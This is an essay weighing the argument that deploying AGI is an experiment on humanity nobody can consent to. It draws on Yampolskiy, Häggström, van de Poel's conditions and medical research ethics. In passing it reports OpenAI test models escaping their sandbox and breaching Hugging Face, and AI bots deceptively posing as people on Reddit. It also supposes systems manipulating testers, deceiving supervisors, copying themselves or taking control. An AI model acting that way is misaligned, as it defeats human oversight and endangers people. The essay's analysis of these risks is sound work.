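# Deploying artificial general intelligence without consent when its effects cannot be predicted

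## The argument that deploying AGI is an experiment nobody agreed to

The consent argument is an objection to deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI system that can do most or all of the intellectual work people can do. Critics argue that deploying such a system makes all of humanity subjects of an experiment that nobody has agreed to join. In the stricter form of the argument, nobody could agree to it, because nobody can predict what the effects would be.

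Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist at the University of Louisville who works on AI safety, made the stricter version of this argument in a 2025 interview on the podcast *The Diary of a CEO*. He said that the subjects of an experiment must understand what they are consenting to. Since they cannot understand an unpredictable system, he argued, they cannot consent, and nobody can ever run the experiment ethically.

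That is quick, and it leans on several claims that a listener might grant without noticing. Written out, the argument has five premises:

1. Deploying AGI exposes everyone to serious effects that nobody can predict.
2. Exposing people in this way is an experiment on them.
3. Experiments on people require their informed consent.
4. Informed consent requires comprehension: people must understand what they are agreeing to before their agreement counts.
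5. Nobody can comprehend effects that nobody can predict.

If all five hold, no one can consent to the deployment of AGI, and deploying it is wrong.

Premises 1 and 2 imply that the public are research subjects. Premise 3 adds a rule from medical research, where informed consent means that a person has been told what they are agreeing to, understands it, and agrees voluntarily. Premises 4 and 5 imply that this rule cannot be satisfied. The final step, from "no one can consent" to "deployment is wrong", also depends on the rule having no exceptions. If some experiments may go ahead without consent, the conclusion does not follow until someone shows that deploying AGI is not one of them.

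Premises 1 and 5 both rely on prediction, which has to mean the same thing in each. *Unpredictability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2019) sets out a proof that nobody can precisely and consistently predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even knowing its final goals. But in a 2026 interview on the podcast Triggernometry, Yampolskiy allowed that he could foresee general trends. For example, he can predict that a stronger chess player will beat him, though not with which moves. The loser of that game understands quite well what is about to happen, so anyone who defends premise 5 has to explain why this coarser understanding falls short of comprehension.

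### What counts as AGI, and as deployment

Definitions of AGI vary, and some are stricter than the one above. The DeepMind Institute, which Google DeepMind launched in September 2026 to publish essays on AGI, reserves the term for a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain (Constantin, 2026, *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute*). Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, has been less precise, calling AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Siegler (2026), in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, took these remarks as a sign that AGI is now a marketing term. There is also no agreed test for AGI. When Brockman and Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, both announced in September 2026 that AGI had arrived, neither gave a definition or a threshold, according to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026).

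Developers disagree about how near AGI is. In June 2026, Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind, said he expected it within three to five years, and in October he shortened that to two to three, according to 澎湃新闻's *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (2026). In September, his co-founder Shane Legg called it premature to declare AGI achieved, while Brockman told reporters that he personally believed OpenAI had reached it, perhaps with its new model GPT-6 Astra, as Fried (2026) reported in *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*.

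Premise 1 of the consent argument is true of Astra if its effects are serious and nobody can predict them, whether or not Astra counts as AGI. If the effects prove mild and foreseeable, the premise is false of Astra even if Brockman is right to call it AGI.

Superintelligence, as distinct from AGI, means an AI system far more capable than humans in nearly every field. Yampolskiy's proof covers only systems smarter than people, not machines that merely match human ability, so premise 1 needs further support if it is to apply to AGI as such. One possible support is that AGI would soon lead to superintelligence, which Yampolskiy expects. Another is that people are bad at foreseeing what any powerful technology will do to a society. Yampolskiy made this point on Triggernometry with the example of Facebook, which he said began as a way for students to find dates and went on to wreck democracy.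 But the same reasoning would apply to many other inventions, and few people think the makers of the telephone needed everyone's informed consent.

Although he objects to deploying AGI, he favours narrow AI systems that are built for one task, such as predicting how proteins fold, and that a person decides to use on a particular problem.

Deployment means putting a system to use where it affects people outside the test, whether inside the developer's company or in public. OpenAI, for example, gave GPT-6 Astra first to a limited set of organisations and planned to open it within days to paying ChatGPT customers and to software developers. Those customers chose to use it. But OpenAI had also put Astra in its "critical" category for cybersecurity, which covers models that can potentially find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected computer systems without step-by-step human guidance. It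 restricted the strongest of those abilities to a small group of trusted testers, but the owner of such a computer system still has a stake in how the release goes, even if they have never opened ChatGPT. The word "everyone" in premise 1 includes people like this owner, who made no choice about the release.

If deploying AGI is wrong because it exposes people who have not agreed to the risk, a developer can commit the same wrong well before release, while the model's use inside the company is less visible. In *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything* (2025), Olle Häggström, a mathematician at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, observed that a developer cannot test a model without first giving it to testers, and that a sufficiently persuasive model might manipulate them. A test can also affect people who have no part in it. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models still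 in testing had escaped from their sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain them, and had breached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

### Consent not given and consent impossible

Much of this debate conflates the complaint that nobody has asked for consent to deploy AGI with the complaint that asking would be useless because nobody is in a position to consent. The first claims less, and it is the one critics usually make in public.

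Yampolskiy himself made this argument on Triggernometry, asking "Do 8 billion people agree to this experiment?" and then whether they wanted their jobs automated. In *Keep the Future Human* (2023), the physicist Anthony Aguirre protested that the discussion of AGI sidelines nearly all of humanity, and urged the groups AGI will affect to demand a say. *The Tyrannical Race to Build Superintelligence*, an opinion essay in Truthdig, argues that AI companies are deploying dangerous technology "without the consent of the people". Aguirre's appeal in particular would be odd coming from someone who held the stronger claim, since there is little point in giving people a say if nothing they say could count as agreement.

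The weaker claim also needs fewer premises, only 1 to 3, along with the fact that no developer has asked the world's population for its consent. It doesn't depend on the effects being unpredictable. Anyone can understand losing a job to a machine, and Häggström expects havoc in every part of the labour market even if the companies' plans succeed. He thinks that this alone makes going ahead without clear democratic consent look like an injustice.

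The stronger claim needs all five premises and restricts developers more. A developer can satisfy the weaker claim by asking people and abiding by their answer, but the stronger claim allows deployment only if the system is made predictable. If Yampolskiy is right that nobody will ever be able to predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, and if comprehension requires that sort of prediction, then the stronger claim permanently rules out deploying superintelligence, which is why he said "never".

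Suppose that every adult on Earth voted on whether to deploy AGI, and three quarters voted yes. The weaker claim would be in difficulty, because people would have been asked and most would have agreed. The remaining quarter might reasonably ask why the result binds them, but that is an objection to majority rule. The stronger claim would survive the vote, at least at first sight, because the voters would have approved something none of them understood, and the number of votes would not make up for that. A defender of the vote could reply that voting differs from signing a consent form. Voters choose governments without foreseeing what those governments will do, and few people conclude that elections authorise nothing. Defenders of the stronger claim therefore need to explain why understanding should matter for a vote in the way it matters for a patient's consent.

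Another awkward consequence of the stronger claim is that a unanimous yes from eight billion people would be void, while a refusal would stand, since a person can decline an experiment without understanding it. Deployment would therefore lack valid consent whatever people wanted. Yampolskiy would presumably accept this, because a rule that protects people from agreeing to what they do not understand is supposed to hold even when they are keen to agree. Others will find it strange that a principle meant to respect people's choices leaves them only one, and will take that as a reason to re-examine premises 4 and 5.

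### The taxi driver and the opening bridge

Häggström used the example of a taxi ride. You are in the back with your two closest relatives when the bridge ahead begins to lift for a ship. The driver, annoyed at the delay, asks whether to try to jump the gap. Jumping would save five minutes, but there is a 1% chance of a crash that kills all four people in the car, or one death per twenty-five jumps on average, so of course you say no.

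Häggström then turned to Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, who in August 2025 was deciding whether to release GPT-5. As in the taxi case, the purpose was harmless, in this instance to give millions of customers a useful product. The worst outcome was again far worse than the best outcome was good, since Häggström thought that an advanced enough model might take control of the world from humans and possibly kill everyone.

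Häggström saw three differences between the driver's case and Altman's. The passengers know the chance of a crash, whereas nobody has a reliable figure for the chance that a new model brings catastrophe. Far more is at stake with the model, since the good it might do far outweighs the driver's five minutes, and the harm could reach eight billion people instead of four. The driver also asks the passengers for permission, while Altman, by Häggström's account, had asked very few people, or perhaps none, for permission to risk their lives. Häggström concluded that all three differences made Altman's duty to hold back even greater than the driver's.

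This seems right about the missing permission, but the other two differences need more support than Häggström gave when he drew the comparison. An unknown probability might be far below 1%, and he granted later in the same paper that he would not object to a traffic manoeuvre with a one in 10<sup>30</sup> chance of disaster. He reaches his conclusion because he puts the risk from the present course of AI development in double-digit percentages, and because he thinks developers must show that the risk is small before they deploy. Both positions are arguable, but neither follows from the taxi comparison. The potential benefits are larger too, so the size of the stakes is not by itself an argument against release.

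It is also difficult to use the taxi to show that consent matters, because most people would condemn jumping the bridge as a terrible gamble before considering who had agreed to it. The manoeuvre with negligible risk is a better test of consent by itself, and Häggström would let the driver perform it without asking. Together, the two cases support a more modest claim than premise 3, namely that permission matters once the danger is large enough to justify asking for it.

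The passengers in the taxi can also give an informed answer, because they know what a bridge is, what a crash is and what the odds are. The example therefore supports only the weaker claim, that people whose lives are at risk deserve to be asked. It would support the stronger claim only if there were no 1% estimate and nobody could say what might happen on the far side of the canal.

The same paper discusses a precedent from the Manhattan Project, the American programme that built the first atomic bomb. Physicists on the project considered whether a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere and end life on Earth. Three of them wrote a report that found this very unlikely but called further work "highly desirable". The project carried out its first test, Trinity, in July 1945, and the atmosphere did not ignite. Häggström's point was that the people in charge had not known for certain that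 it couldn't. OpenAI has likewise released GPT-5 and several successors without the catastrophe he feared, but that doesn't show that the releases were permissible.

Nobody asked the world to consent to the Trinity nuclear test. Wartime secrecy aside, somebody could have, because the danger could be explained in one sentence that anyone can follow: the test might set fire to the atmosphere, though the scientists think this very unlikely. The worst outcome that Häggström fears from AI can also be explained in one sentence. Anyone who claims that consent to AGI is impossible, and not merely that it hasn't been given, therefore has to argue that such a sentence leaves out too much of what people would be agreeing to.

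Trinity was clearly an experiment, but the jump over the canal is not, because the driver only wants to get across and isn't trying to learn anything. The passengers would still have a grievance if the driver jumped without asking them, which suggests that a complaint against AI developers might not need premise 2. Häggström's version does without it, and he doubts that the medical notion of informed consent suits projects on this scale. Yampolskiy's version cannot drop the premise so easily, because he bases his demand for comprehension on the ethics of research on human subjects, which applies to AI companies only if they are doing such research.

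## Whether releasing a technology counts as an experiment on the public

Premise 2 of the consent argument is that exposing people to serious effects nobody can predict is an experiment on them. Ibo van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, traces this idea to a 1983 textbook, *Ethics in Engineering*, in which Mike Martin and Roland Schinzinger described engineering as a form of social experimentation. They concluded that engineers must get informed consent from the public, as medical researchers must from their subjects. Wolfgang Krohn and Johannes Weyer made a similar case in their 1994 article "Society as a laboratory", which dealt mainly with technologies whose risks nobody can foresee.

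The observation behind both works, that some effects of a technology appear only through use, is hard to dispute. Engineers can measure on a test track how quickly a driverless car brakes, but not what happens to bus services once half a town owns one. An AI developer can likewise check before release whether a system writes working code, but not what it will do to programmers' wages, because that depends on what millions of people decide once they have it. An expert group advising the European Commission wrote in 2007 that "we are in an unavoidably experimental state", and complained that public debate usually leaves this out.

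### Van de Poel's conditions

Van de Poel, a philosopher of technology at Delft University of Technology, has worked this idea out in the most detail. He calls a technology experimental if people have too little experience operating it to readily judge its social benefits and risks. By this definition, Google's camera-equipped glasses were experimental, but a new bridge of a familiar design is not. Nuclear power is no longer experimental in some respects, after more than fifty years of operation, but people can learn little from that experience about storing its waste for 10,000 years.

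Van de Poel's definition depends on experience with the technology, so a company can run an experiment in his sense without trying to learn anything. AGI would qualify easily because nobody has lived with it, but a small update to a familiar chatbot might not. He admits that it is hard to say which technologies qualify.

To decide when such experiments are acceptable, van de Poel started from four principles of medical ethics: do no harm, do good, respect people's autonomy, and be just. He matched each article of three codes for research on human subjects, including the Nuremberg Code, to the principle behind it. Then he asked whether each requirement made sense outside medicine. Some carried over almost unchanged, such as the duty to monitor an experiment for signs of harm. Where a requirement didn't fit, he looked for another way to serve the same principle, and he ended up with sixteen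 conditions.

Van de Poel did not require individual informed consent for experimental technologies. He argued that nobody can identify everyone a technology will affect, that one person's refusal would block it however large the benefits, and that the information a rational person would need may not exist yet. The last point is close to premise 5 of the consent argument, but he drew nearly the opposite conclusion from Yampolskiy's. He thought that if nobody can give informed consent to an experimental technology, then informed consent is the wrong test for it. He required instead that the subjects be informed, that democratically legitimate bodies approve the experiment, that the subjects be able to influence how it runs, and that they be able to withdraw.

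He also relaxed the rule on benefits. Medical codes require a study's expected benefits to outweigh its risks, but nobody can weigh risks they can't estimate, so he required only that it be reasonable to expect some social benefit, which any AGI developer could show. His seven conditions on preventing harm are stricter. They include containing the risks, scaling up deliberately, and being able and willing to change or stop the experiment.

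The release of GPT-6 Astra and the escape of OpenAI's test models, both described above, offer some evidence of how well an AGI release would meet these conditions.

Van de Poel wants developers to try every other reasonable way of learning about the risks, such as laboratory tests, before exposing the public to them. OpenAI does test its models, but the Hugging Face breach came from a test and also counts against the company on containment. In its favour, OpenAI restricted Astra's strongest hacking abilities.

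OpenAI planned only days between Astra's limited release and its wider one. That may be enough time to find a bug or an obvious way around the safeguards, but not to find out how a model affects employment. Van de Poel's reasons for scaling up gradually are to avoid large-scale harm and to learn more from each stage, and a stage that ends before its effects show does little for either. *Ethical procedures for responsible experimental evaluation of AI-based education interventions* (Dekker, Bredeweg and colleagues, 2025) applies the conditions to software in schools and proposes small tests in controlled settings before any field experiment. On its six-level scale of automation, this sequence is advisable at the lower levels and compulsory from the fourth, where teachers begin to hand oversight to the software. AGI would presumably be at the top of any such scale.

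Van de Poel's condition that it must be possible to stop the experiment is easier to meet while a system runs only on the developer's own computers, because the developer can turn it off. It becomes much harder to meet once outsiders have copies, or once hospitals and banks depend on the service. Van de Poel also requires willingness to stop, which is difficult for outsiders to judge when a company has paying customers and close competitors.

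An AGI release most clearly fails the requirement that people be able to withdraw from an experiment. Van de Poel distinguished risks to individuals, such as those from nanoparticles in sunscreen, from collective risks, such as a nuclear meltdown. People worried about the sunscreen can stop buying it, and ChatGPT customers can close their accounts, but the owner of a computer system that the technology exposes to attack has no such way to withdraw.

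Approval by a democratically legitimate body is at least possible, but Van de Poel did not say which public that body should represent. The approval of one country's parliament would mean little to people elsewhere who face the same risk.

A developer that failed some of these conditions would not automatically have to stop. Van de Poel treats them as duties that weightier moral reasons can override, and he warns against using them as a checklist. Someone who accepts premise 2 because of his work therefore has a demanding list of questions to ask AI companies, but is not committed to supporting a ban.

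### What the word "experiment" has to mean

Research law uses a narrower definition. The US rules for research on human subjects apply to systematic investigations designed to contribute to generalisable knowledge. A company that launches a product to sell it is not conducting such an investigation, even if it learns a lot from the launch. Similarly, when a hospital tries a new safety routine on its own wards, the authorities often classify this as quality improvement, which the research rules do not cover.

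Scientists, too, usually mean something narrower by "experiment" than van de Poel does. Kroes (2015), in *Experiments on Socio-Technical Systems*, argued that introducing a technology into society is not a genuine experiment, because a genuine experiment has an experimenter who stands outside the system, sets the conditions and decides when to begin and end. When a technology depends on laws, institutions and the people who operate it, nobody is in that position. Operators go on strike or depart from the protocol for their own reasons, and companies and regulators redesign parts of the system from within while it runs. Kroes concluded that people should be careful about applying moral rules written for laboratory experiments, including informed consent, to such technologies, though he did not think the difference made them any safer.

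An AGI release would also lack a control group, and it is hard to see how to create one. If a developer released the system in only half the world's countries, workers in the other half would still compete with firms that had access to it, and a cyberattack carried out with its help could cross any border.

The *Editors' Overview* of a journal issue on the subject summarises Sven Ove Hansson's distinction between epistemic experiments, which seek general knowledge, and action-guiding ones, which test whether something works. A gardener who plants a new variety of bean to see whether it will grow is running an action-guiding experiment, and wants a good crop more than a general truth about beans. Many AI releases resemble this, so they can count as experiments without looking like clinical trials. But the rules on consent developed around medical research, and few people think that every attempt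 to find out whether something works requires the same protections.

This creates a problem for the consent argument, which needs a single meaning of "experiment" that makes both premise 2 and premise 3 true. Releasing AGI is clearly an experiment in van de Poel's broad sense, but it doesn't follow that such experiments require everyone's informed consent, and he denies that they do. Experiments on people in the narrow sense used in research law normally do require consent, but an ordinary product launch isn't one of them.

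A critic of AI companies could answer that the label "experiment" is unimportant, drop premise 2 as Häggström does, and argue directly that exposing people to risks nobody understands requires their consent.

Martin Peterson, a philosopher at Texas A&M University, argued in a 2013 paper that new technologies should not be treated as social experiments. Van de Poel's reply, *Why New Technologies Should be Conceived as Social Experiments* (2013), restates the objection that treating technologies as social experiments replaces the question of whether a technology is ethically acceptable with the question of whether it is an acceptable social experiment. The summary of a later textbook chapter by Peterson, *Technology Assessments and Social Experiments* (Oxford University Press), suggests that the change is appealing because the new question might be easier to answer. In *What is the Point of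 Thinking of New Technologies as Social Experiments?* (2017), Peterson criticised three possible motives for making the change.

The objection is strong against anyone who thinks that calling AGI an experiment settles whether it is wrong. It is weaker against van de Poel, who wants to change when people ask whether it is wrong. His project description for 4TU, a federation of Dutch technical universities, blames the stalemate between supporters and opponents of new technologies on their shared assumption that society decides once whether to allow a technology. If people will learn its effects only gradually, they need to be able to revise that decision. This is a good reason to monitor AGI after release, but not to require everyone's consent to the first release.

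### Whether it is worse to experiment without a control group

A release without a control group exposes people to the same unknown effects as a careful trial would, and produces less knowledge. Someone defending an AI company might use these definitions to argue that the company has not experimented on anyone, but it would be strange if exposing people to those effects less carefully were more acceptable.

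Many people object to an experiment comparing two policies even when neither policy is objectionable on its own. *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments* (Meyer, Heck and colleagues, 2019) reported 16 studies with 5,873 participants. In one, 413 people read about a hospital director who wanted to reduce deadly infections by reminding doctors of standard precautions. Some read that he had the precautions printed on the back of doctors' badges, and others that he put them on a poster in each treatment room. The rest read that he ran an experiment, assigning patients at random to the badge or the poster. Each participant rated the appropriateness of one decision from 1 to 5. The badge averaged 3.93, the poster 4.35 and the experiment 2.74.

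Meyer and colleagues found the same pattern when the choice was between two blood pressure drugs and participants had no reason to prefer either one. They also found it among healthcare workers, and in six of seven scenarios outside the hospital, including one about the design of driverless cars. The exception was a scenario about basic income.

In the four studies whose comments the researchers analysed, 18% of the people who read about an experiment complained that nobody had asked or told the patients. Fewer than 1% of those who read about a single policy made that complaint, although the director had not asked those patients either. About a quarter of those who read about an experiment objected to experimenting as such, some with phrases like "guinea pigs", compared with one of the 791 people who read about an untested policy for everyone.

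Researchers dispute how much this proves. In *Experimentation Aversion*, Dietvorst, Mislavsky and Simonsohn (2019) explained the pattern with an example about desserts. If 30% of people can't eat dairy and another 30% can't eat peanuts, a dairy dessert and a peanut dessert are each objectionable to 30% of people, but an experiment that assigns them at random is objectionable to 60%, even if nobody objects to experiments themselves. The researchers re-analysed seven of the scenarios by estimating how people would have rated whichever policy they liked less. The experiments had an average rating of 3.48, compared with 3.44 for the less-liked policies, so the aversion disappeared.

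In reply, Heck, Chabris and colleagues (2020), in *Objecting to experiments even while approving of the policies or treatments*, had 1,955 people each rate both policies and the experiment. In four of five scenarios, participants on average rated the experiment below the policy they liked less. Across all five, 24% objected to the experiment but to neither policy. This answers the dessert problem for a sizeable minority, though 37% ranked the experiment best of the three options.

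A Danish-based team later repeated one of the studies exactly and got the same result, but did not find a general aversion to experiments in six versions with altered wording and more ways to respond. Team member Christian Elbæk said in Aarhus BSS's *Researchers dismantle research bomb* that the earlier studies were far too narrow to support a general claim. Bas, Vosgerau and Ciulli (2023), in *No evidence that experiment aversion is not a robust empirical phenomenon*, objected that the team had changed too many things at once for anyone to tell which mattered. It seems safe to say that some people judge a comparison more harshly than the policies being compared, but it is unclear how many do, or how often.

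Even a modest version of the finding causes problems for both sides of the AGI debate. The company can't excuse itself by saying it had no control group, since the people exposed are no better off without one. But the critic can't assume that the word "experiment" identifies a special wrong either, because part of its force may come from people reacting differently to the same risks when someone is recording the results. *Why Do Experiments Make People Uneasy?* (Marginal Revolution, 2019) notes that every change to Facebook is a test without a control group, yet few users complain about the changes. It would be consistent to require consent for both trials and untested policies, or for neither, and the studies don't show which is right.

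Participants in Meyer's studies compared two policies that most people found acceptable. But people who object to deploying AGI find it unacceptable, and would object to giving it to everyone as much as to giving it to half the population. Meyer's results are therefore not evidence that these objectors are confused.

### Two experiments that nobody agreed to

In January 2012 Facebook altered the news feeds of almost 690,000 users for a week to test whether moods spread between people. It hid some cheerful posts from one group and some gloomy posts from another, and found that moods did spread, but very slightly. When the results appeared in the journal PNAS in 2014, with co-authors from Cornell University, many people were outraged that Facebook had not asked its users. According to the paper, users had consented by accepting the company's data policy when they signed up. Cornell had not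 required a full ethics review, because Facebook had run the experiment itself. In a later expression of concern, PNAS accepted that Facebook, as a private company, did not have to follow the federal research rules, but questioned whether the study had respected the principle of informed consent.

Researchers at the University of Zurich ran a more intrusive study on Reddit, in a forum where people invite others to change their minds. *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) describes how AI bots posed as real people, including rape survivors and therapists, and used what forum members had written online to make their arguments more persuasive. The bots posted about 1,700 comments in 404 discussions without the forum's knowledge. When the study came to light in 2025, the forum's moderators and Reddit condemned it, and Reddit made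 legal demands. The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning, and the team decided not to publish.

The Facebook and Reddit studies were both experiments in the narrow sense, with a hypothesis and an intervention, so premise 2 is true of them without any argument about definitions. They also suggest that much of the wrong can lie in something other than the experimenting. If a marketing firm had filled the same Reddit forum with fake rape survivors to sell something, and had kept no data, forum members would have had at least as much to complain about. Dietvorst and colleagues think the well-known controversies, including Facebook's, arose because the experiments contained treatments that were objectionable in themselves. This explanation fits the Reddit case well but the Facebook case less well, because the company was already deciding every day which posts each user saw, and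 few people had protested.

The Zurich researchers worked for a university whose ethics committee could reprimand them afterwards. Facebook had no equivalent duty to answer to such a committee, and AI companies releasing products generally don't either. A study of how AI persuades a few hundred people can therefore face closer ethical scrutiny than the release of a persuasive AI system to millions. This is a good reason to scrutinize releases more closely, whether or not anyone calls them experiments.

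### Staged release and the step that cannot be taken back

OpenAI and other developers answer the charge that they are gambling with the public by defending staged release, which they often call iterative deployment, as a way to learn in small steps. A developer releases a system of moderate ability, watches how people use and misuse it, corrects what goes wrong, and applies the lessons to the next, more capable system. This also gives schools, employers and governments time to adjust. These developers see the alternative as building AGI in private and then releasing it to a world with no experience of anything like it.

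Van de Poel traces the case for small steps to the philosopher Karl Popper, who preferred piecemeal reform to revolution, and to the political scientist Charles Lindblom, who thought that planners know too little to do better than muddle through by trial and error. David Collingridge, a later writer on technology policy, described the dilemma that makes small steps attractive. While a technology is new, people can still change it but don't know what it will do, and by the time they know, it may be too entrenched to change. Small steps are supposed to let people learn a technology's effects while they can still change it.

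A developer who defends staged release in this way has more or less conceded premise 2, because releasing systems in order to learn what they do to people is in some sense an experiment. The concession is stronger if the company monitors its releases systematically and publishes general findings, since this comes closer to the legal definition of research than releasing a model without monitoring its effects.

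The method works only if each mistake is small enough to survive and correct before the next step. Kroes pointed out that stopping an experiment does not guarantee this. Engineers who load a beam until it buckles can end the test, but the beam stays bent. An experiment can also destroy the means of stopping it, as Kroes illustrated with the test that led to the Chernobyl disaster. An AI system capable enough to copy itself to other computers, or to interfere with the people and software supervising it, could also destroy the means of stopping the experiment. The July escape was a mild case, since the models did not prevent OpenAI from dealing with it.

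Less dramatic steps can be irreversible too. A developer that publishes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, can't recall the copies. If employers dismiss their translators and the translators retrain, withdrawing the software two years later will not restore the profession. Van de Poel's final condition requires harm to be reversible or, failing that, compensated. This condition could be met for the translators, but not for human extinction, which would leave nobody to compensate.

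Experience with a weaker system helps developers predict how a stronger one will behave only if the two fail in similar ways. The failures that critics fear most, such as a system successfully deceiving its supervisors, require abilities that weaker systems may lack. If so, a long run of harmless releases would be poor evidence that a stronger system is safe. Developers can reply that abilities tend to appear in clumsy forms before they become dangerous, so a careful observer will get some warning. This may be true, and it is partly an empirical question, but a developer would have to rely on an uncertain answer when deciding whether to release the stronger system.

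Releasing increasingly capable AI systems in stages is very probably safer than releasing the most capable one all at once, which is the comparison developers usually have in mind. But this does not show that the sequence should continue all the way to AGI. To justify that, a developer would need some reason to think that the next step can be undone, or that people could tolerate the worst it could do.

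## What research ethics requires for consent, and when it allows research without it

Premise 3 of the consent argument is that experiments on people require their informed consent. The best-known source for this requirement is the Nuremberg Code, which American judges wrote in 1947 when they convicted a group of Nazi doctors of experimenting on concentration camp prisoners. The doctors had frozen prisoners, infected them with diseases and starved them of oxygen, killing many of them. The Code begins, "The voluntary consent of the human subject is absolutely essential", and it makes no exceptions. Taken literally, it rules out research on small children and unconscious patients as well as on prisoners.

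For the next twenty-five years, most doctors elsewhere acted as if the Code applied only to Nazis. In *Four Paradigms of Clinical Research*, Emanuel and Grady write that research subjects in this period were protected mainly by the researcher's own judgment, and that a series of scandals brought the period to an end. In 1963 doctors at the Jewish Chronic Disease Hospital in Brooklyn injected live cancer cells into elderly patients without telling them what the injections contained. In 1966 Henry Beecher, a Harvard anaesthetist, described 22 unethical studies by respectable researchers. In 1972 the public learned that the US Public Health Service had spent forty years watching syphilis progress in about 400 Black men around Tuskegee, Alabama. It had told the men they were being treated, and had withheld penicillin long after other doctors were prescribing it.

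Congress responded by setting up a commission, whose Belmont Report of 1979 still underlies the American rules. The commission based consent on a principle of respect for persons. *Disentangling informing participants from obtaining their consent* points out that this principle combined a duty to acknowledge people's autonomy with a duty to protect those who have less of it. The report therefore provided for people who cannot consent, whom the Nuremberg Code had excluded from research.

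The Declaration of Helsinki, doctors' own international code for medical research, dates from 1964. According to the World Medical Association's *Background information on the Declaration of Helsinki*, it was written to protect people from unethical medical experiments. The 2024 revision calls people in studies "participants" instead of "subjects" and tells researchers to engage with their communities before, during and after a study. It requires free and informed consent from everyone capable of giving it. But it lets researchers enrol an unconscious patient without consent if the condition under study prevents consent, no representative is available, the study cannot wait, and an ethics committee has approved the reasons.

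Premise 3 therefore matches the Nuremberg Code of 1947 better than the rules researchers follow today. An AI release also differs from the scandals because the developer has not chosen the people its product will affect and has no easy way to ask for their consent. The doctors in Brooklyn had chosen their patients and could have asked each of them in five minutes.

### What a bystander could agree to

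According to *Ethical issues posed by cluster randomized trials in health research* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2011), consent is valid if the person has the mental capacity to choose, is free to choose, has adequate information and understands what is at stake. Research ethics codes add a right to leave the study. A bookkeeper in Lisbon might never have opened ChatGPT, but their employer, bank and hospital may all soon rely on AGI.

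A person affected by the release could receive adequate disclosure, or something close to it. The developer could publish the purpose of the release, its test results and its estimate of the dangers. It could not tell her about effects that nobody has foreseen, but researchers testing a new drug can't do that either. They tell their first volunteers that the long-term effects are unknown. Whether disclosure would give her comprehension depends on how much of an unknown risk a person must understand, which premises 4 and 5 discuss.

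Voluntariness is harder. Nobody is threatening the bookkeeper, but her choice is free only if she can refuse, and refusing would change nothing. This problem also arises in medical cluster randomised trials, in which researchers assign whole villages, schools or hospitals to different treatments. The *Ottawa Statement on the Ethical Design and Conduct of Cluster Randomized Trials* (Weijer, Grimshaw and colleagues, 2012), the main guidelines for such trials, notes that people may be unable to avoid a treatment that reaches their whole group, and so cannot meaningfully refuse it.

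The right to withdraw is limited even in medicine. A participant who leaves a vaccine trial stays vaccinated, although the researchers must stop giving her injections and taking her blood. A bookkeeper could not withdraw from the deployment of AGI even to that extent, because it would affect the pay for her work wherever she went.

A person affected by AGI would be unable to refuse or withdraw even if its developer could foresee every effect. People who live beside a planned motorway are in the same position. A critic who objects only that people cannot understand what they would be consenting to therefore leaves out an objection that would remain even if prediction improved.

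It is less clear that research ethics requires anyone to ask her. The Ottawa Statement counts people as participants if a treatment is intended for them, if researchers directly target their surroundings, or if researchers collect data about them by interacting with them or obtaining identifiable private information. Patients whose doctors receive extra training in a trial are not participants, even though the training is meant to change their care. By this definition, the bookkeeper would probably not be a participant either, even if releasing AGI were research.

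But the reason for leaving out the patients does not apply to the bookkeeper. Weijer and colleagues argued that a doctor who has attended the training still has a duty to act in each patient's interests. An employer deciding whether AGI can do the bookkeeper's job has no comparable duty to her.

American federal regulations give bystanders little protection from the risks of research. They mention only an obligation to minimise risks to research subjects, according to *Environmental Health Research Involving Human Subjects*. Steel (2026), in *Why Engage Communities in Biomedical Research?*, adds that they set no specific limit on the risk to anyone else and do not require anyone else's consent. This gap is most worrying in challenge studies, where researchers deliberately infect volunteers, who might then infect their neighbours.

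A commissioned report on proposed Zika virus challenge studies took a stricter view, concluding that researchers must reduce the risks to bystanders to near zero because bystanders generally cannot know about the risks, protect themselves or consent. One way to do this is to isolate volunteers while they are contagious, as described in *Human infection challenge studies in endemic settings and/or low-income and middle-income countries*.

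The Zika standard is probably the best support in medical ethics for critics of AGI, because it treats bystanders' inability to consent as a reason to limit risk very strictly. A developer would have to show that the danger to people like the bookkeeper was close to zero, which would be hard for OpenAI after the Hugging Face breach. But the standard would still allow a release that posed very little danger to bystanders, even without their consent, so it supports a weaker rule than premise 3.

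### Safeguards that apply even when subjects agree

Most of the Nuremberg Code's ten points set requirements other than consent, including animal experiments beforehand, qualified researchers, and a scientist who is ready to stop if the subject is in danger. One point forbids any experiment that researchers already have reason to believe will cause death or disabling injury, even if the volunteers consent, except perhaps when the doctors are themselves subjects.

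Under modern rules, an ethics committee must approve a study before researchers recruit anyone, and it must be satisfied that they have minimized the risks. A treatment must also meet the standard of clinical equipoise, which means expert practitioners honestly disagree about whether it is better than existing care. Procedures that serve only the research, such as extra blood tests, must carry risks that are reasonable for the knowledge they will produce. In many trials, an independent committee watches the data as they come in and can recommend stopping early.

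Equipoise requires a treatment to be comparable with competent care, as well as disagreement among experts about it. An AI company therefore could not establish equipoise just by showing that experts disagree about AGI. If a sizeable minority of cardiologists thought a new drug might kill everyone who took it, and people who did not, no committee would accept the disagreement among cardiologists as grounds for a trial.

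These safeguards weaken the case for centring the argument on consent. The imaginary world vote in favour of AGI would satisfy none of them. Someone who puts the risk of catastrophe as high as Häggström does need not show that consent is impossible, because an ethics committee that shared this estimate would reject the proposal for its risk before considering consent.

### Waivers when the risk is minimal

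Research can also go ahead without consent when it poses very little risk. Sen and colleagues list four conditions under which the main US regulation, 45 CFR 46.116, lets an ethics committee waive consent. The study must pose no more than minimal risk, the waiver must not harm the subjects' rights or welfare, the research must not be practicable without the waiver, and the researchers must, where appropriate, give subjects relevant information afterwards. A later revision added a condition about identifiable records and samples.

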